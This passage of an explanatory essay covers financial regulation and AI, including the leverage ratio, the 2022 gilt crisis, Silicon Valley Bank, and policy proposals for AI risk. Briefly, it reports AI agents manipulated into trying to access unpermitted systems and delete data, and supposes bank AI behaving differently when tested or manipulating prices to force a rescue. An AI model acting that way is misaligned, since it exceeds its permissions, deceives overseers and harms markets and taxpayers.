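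Regulators can only ban products they know about, and sellers adapt to restrictions. After ESMA limited leverage on contracts for difference in 2018, it had to warn firms against steering clients into professional status or towards affiliates outside the EU. AI could help sellers redesign banned products much faster. A rule that sets how a product must be built, like Zuckerman's prescribed network for CDOs, would be harder to evade because sellers would have to prove compliance before selling the product.

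### Capital and the leverage ratio

If a bad product reaches the market, the damage to the economy depends heavily on how much capital (their own money, rather than borrowed money) its owners have. A bank's main capital requirement depends on the estimated risk of its assets. A loan with a risk weight of 20% counts at a fifth of its value, and large banks can use their own models to calculate many of these weights. An error in a model can therefore leave a bank with too little capital. The leverage ratio guards against this by setting a minimum level of capital relative to the bank's total exposures, regardless of their risk weights.

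The table shows both requirements for an imaginary British bank with £100 billion of assets. It uses the Bank of England's benchmark of 13% of risk-weighted assets and its 3.25% minimum leverage ratio, leaving out extra buffers.

| Average risk weight from the bank's model | Capital under the risk-weighted requirement | Capital under the leverage ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | £5.2 billion | £3.25 billion |
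| 20% | £2.6 billion | £3.25 billion |
| 10% | £1.3 billion | £3.25 billion |

If a new AI model mistakenly cut the average risk weight from 40% to 10%, the leverage ratio would still require the bank to hold £3.25 billion of capital, even if nobody noticed the mistake.

In July 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee proposed loosening this safeguard. The committee would cut the minimum from 3.25% to 3%, add a buffer of 0.25% that it could release in a crisis, and remove another buffer that varies with the credit cycle. With some related changes, this would lower large banks' overall capital requirement by about 0.2 percentage points, or £2 billion for a bank with £1 trillion of exposures.

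The argument for the change is that banks hesitate to use capital in a crisis if that would breach a requirement, so they cut lending when the economy most needs it. A buffer that the authorities can release avoids this. But the committee noted that complex and opaque lending had grown, and that the leverage ratio may be particularly useful for such lending because its risk is easy to mismeasure. It said it would check whether the changes left gaps. The reduction is small, but it weakens the capital rule that protects best against a mistake in everyone's models.

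### The gilt crisis of 2022

Capital rules for banks did little to protect British pension funds in September 2022. Many had invested through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which used borrowed money to hold British government bonds (gilts). Long-dated gilts and a pension fund's future obligations both rise in value when interest rates fall, so the strategy was meant to reduce risk.

On Friday 23 September, the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Interest rates on 30-year gilts rose from about 3.8% the day before to more than 5% the following Wednesday. Suppose an LDI fund held £100 of 30-year gilts, bought with £75 of debt and £25 of its own money. A rise of one percentage point in rates would cut the value of the gilts by roughly 18%, to £82. That would leave the fund with £7 of its own money and raise its leverage from 4 to almost 12.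 To get back to 4, it would have to sell £54 of gilts or quickly get more cash from its pension funds.

The funds sold gilts, which raised interest rates further and forced more sales. Bank of England researchers later attributed at least half of the fall in gilt prices to this forced selling. Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor, told Parliament that the funds might have had to sell at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts in a short time, in a market that had been trading about £12 billion a day. Most of the pension funds were solvent, because higher interest rates had reduced the cost of their future pensions, but the funds couldn't raise cash in time.

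On Wednesday 28 September, five days after the announcement, the Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of gilts a day. The 30-year rate fell by about one percentage point that day. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts over 13 working days and had sold them all by January, at a profit of around £3.8 billion. Regulators then told LDI funds to hold enough cash and other resources to survive a rise in gilt rates of at least 2.5 percentage points. In 2026, the war in the Middle East caused another bout of volatility, and hedge funds made the price swings larger by selling gilts. The market kept working without a repeat of 2022, and the Bank of England partly credits the stronger LDI funds.

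### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank also got into trouble with safe, simple bonds. It had invested its customers' deposits in long-dated US government and mortgage bonds, whose value fell when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, it had about $15 billion of unrealised losses on its main bond portfolio, nearly as much as its $16 billion of capital. Accounting rules let it leave those losses out when calculating its capital because it planned to keep the bonds until they matured.

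Silicon Valley Bank's model had shown that rising rates would push it over its risk limit. According to the Federal Reserve's later review, the bank responded in April 2022 by assuming that its depositors would stay longer. This lowered the measured risk but left its bond holdings unchanged. Ten years earlier, managers at JPMorgan had also adjusted a model instead of the position.

The run was over in less than two days:

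- On Wednesday 8 March, after the stock market closed, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise $2.25 billion.
- On Thursday, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits.
- By Friday morning, the bank expected withdrawals of another $100 billion. Regulators closed it before noon in New York.

Most of the safeguards were too weak or too slow. Deposit insurance covered $250,000 per customer, but about 94% of the bank's deposits were above that limit. The bank was not due to take its first stress test until 2024, and the Federal Reserve's recent tests had used scenarios in which interest rates fell in a crisis. The bank was exempt from the main liquidity rule, which requires banks to have enough cash and easily sold assets for 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Under that rule, banks assume that companies will withdraw at most 40% of ordinary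 uninsured deposits in a month, but this bank's customers tried to withdraw about 80% of all deposits in two days. The bank could have borrowed from the Federal Reserve against its bonds, but it hadn't prepared enough of them as collateral and couldn't move the rest in time.

On Sunday 12 March the authorities guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. The Federal Reserve offered other banks loans for up to a year against government-backed bonds, which it valued at face value even if their market price was much lower. Other banks paid more than $16 billion through a special levy to cover the cost of the guarantee. The American economy grew by almost 3% that year.

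The authorities prevented wider damage, but only by going beyond the normal rules. Since 2008, many countries have had plans to "resolve" a failing bank, which means keeping its essential services running while its shareholders and creditors take the losses. When Credit Suisse failed a week after Silicon Valley Bank, the Swiss authorities had such a plan but arranged a state-supported takeover by UBS instead. Nobody has yet tested a full resolution on a bank of that size.

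Both central banks could also tell what a government bond would pay if its owner kept it to maturity, so they could decide quickly how much to lend or pay. In Harari's scenario, a central bank asked to lend against a product that only an AI can value might lend too little to stop the run, or so much that taxpayers take the loss. It would also be hard to resolve a bank that held such products over a weekend, because someone has to estimate what its assets are worth.

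### Risk outside the banks

Tighter rules for banks have helped push some risk elsewhere. The Bank of England lists high leverage, complexity and opacity among the weaknesses of private credit. In the first half of 2026, several private credit funds limited withdrawals after many investors asked for their money back.

Banks also pay outside investors to take on losses from their loans. This can work well, but some investors borrow from banks to do it. Suppose a bank passes the first £80 million of losses on its loans to a fund that has put up £30 million of its own money and borrowed £50 million from other banks. If the losses reach £80 million and the fund has no other assets, the other banks lose £50 million. Each bank may think it has reduced its risk, although most of the risk has stayed in the banking system.

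In 2025 the Bank of England created a facility that can lend to pension funds, insurers and LDI funds in a crisis. It would have helped in 2022, but it accepts only gilts as collateral, so it wouldn't help a private credit fund holding loans that nobody wants to buy.

### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The main international guidance on AI comes from the Financial Stability Board, which published a draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in June and the final version on 15 October. Four of the 12 practices concern how a firm governs AI as a whole, such as by making clear who is responsible for it. The other eight concern individual systems, including their data, testing, human oversight, security and outside suppliers. Under the guidance, a firm that can't explain a system should consider a more explainable one or add other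 controls.

DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) uses a case from the final report to show why testing matters. A large life insurer found in tests that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

The practices are voluntary, and the Board calls them a menu rather than a standard. Their larger weakness, which kill switches share, is that they address one firm at a time. They do ask firms to consider how concentrated their suppliers are, but a firm can't easily find out what its competitors' agents would do.

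### Labels, shared losses and larger buffers

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, make broader proposals for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's whole financial system. They think existing tools are probably enough if regulators adjust them, but they base this on AI as it was in autumn 2025.

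One proposal is to use labels to inform customers when and how a financial product uses AI. Such a label might help someone choosing an investment fund, but most firms already use AI for something, so it could soon appear on nearly every financial product. Buyers also would not learn from it whether anyone understands the product. A label showing whether a person can check the price without the AI would be more useful against Harari's scenario.

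Cecchetti and colleagues also suggest that AI providers should share the losses when their systems cause harm. The 5% rule, by contrast, applies to the seller of the product. Sharing losses would give AI companies a reason to care about rare disasters. But most providers are outside both the EU and financial regulation, and courts would first need clear rules about who is responsible for an AI's actions. Providers might also buy insurance, but if a few insurers covered most of them, one widely shared fault could bankrupt those insurers.

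The third proposal is to adjust capital and liquidity requirements for the speed and scale of AI, with extra capital for banks that use it carelessly. This would work even if nobody could explain the AI. The right levels are hard to choose, though, because there has been no AI-driven crisis to measure. If regulators set them too high, more lending may move to firms that the rules don't cover. AI may also help banks find ways around any precise rule, as Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) warn in a policy brief. For instance, a bank that has to prepare for 30 days of withdrawals can replace some of its funding with loans due on day 31.

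### Official AI and automatic lending

Danielsson and Uthemann want the authorities to have their own AI systems, which would connect directly to banks' systems to test how they would respond to a new rule or a sudden shock. The authorities would combine the responses, send the result back and repeat this until they could see where the reactions led. The Bank of England ran a similar exercise with people in 2024, but AI could do many more rounds much faster. Firms would also have to list the AI they use for important tasks in an official registry, which would show how many of them depend on the same model.

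One obstacle is cost, which Danielsson and Uthemann (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025) put at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars for a first-rate AI system. They doubt that most authorities could build one and suggest working with a local supplier instead. The bigger problem is that a bank's AI might recognise the exercise as a test and respond differently in a real crisis, when the bank's survival is at stake. A direct link between the central bank and every large bank would also be an attractive target for hackers. The registry is cheaper and less risky, and it would provide information that regulators currently lack.

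Their most ambitious proposal is for central banks to commit in advance to lending that starts automatically. Their run-or-stay model shows how this could work. Suppose a run succeeds whenever the share of investors whose exit would break the financial system is below 50%, and that share is currently 40%. If the central bank has promised enough lending to cover another 20%, the share rises to 60%, so investors with accurate information have no reason to run and the central bank may never have to lend.

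The main objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose a fund fears that its assets could fall by 30%, so it keeps £30 of its own money for every £100 it holds. If the central bank promises to prevent any fall of more than 10%, £10 per £100 looks like enough, and the fund can hold three times as much with the same money. An AI system that searches for profit would probably find this opportunity quickly. It might even push prices down to the point where the central bank has promised to step in, to force the kind of rescue Brunnermeier warns about.

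Danielsson and Uthemann do not discuss this drawback in their paper. A central bank could reduce it by charging firms in advance for access, lending at a high interest rate, and limiting the leverage of any firm that uses the facility. Each of these measures would make the promise less generous, and so less effective at stopping a run.

An automatic lender also has to distinguish a panic from a real loss. It would have worked well in September 2022, when gilts were still certain to pay what they promised. In 2007 it might have lent against AAA-rated CDOs at close to face value. Restricting automatic lending to government bonds would avoid that mistake, but it would leave out the products Harari worries about. People would still have to decide whether to lend against those products, and they would need more time than a fast run allows.
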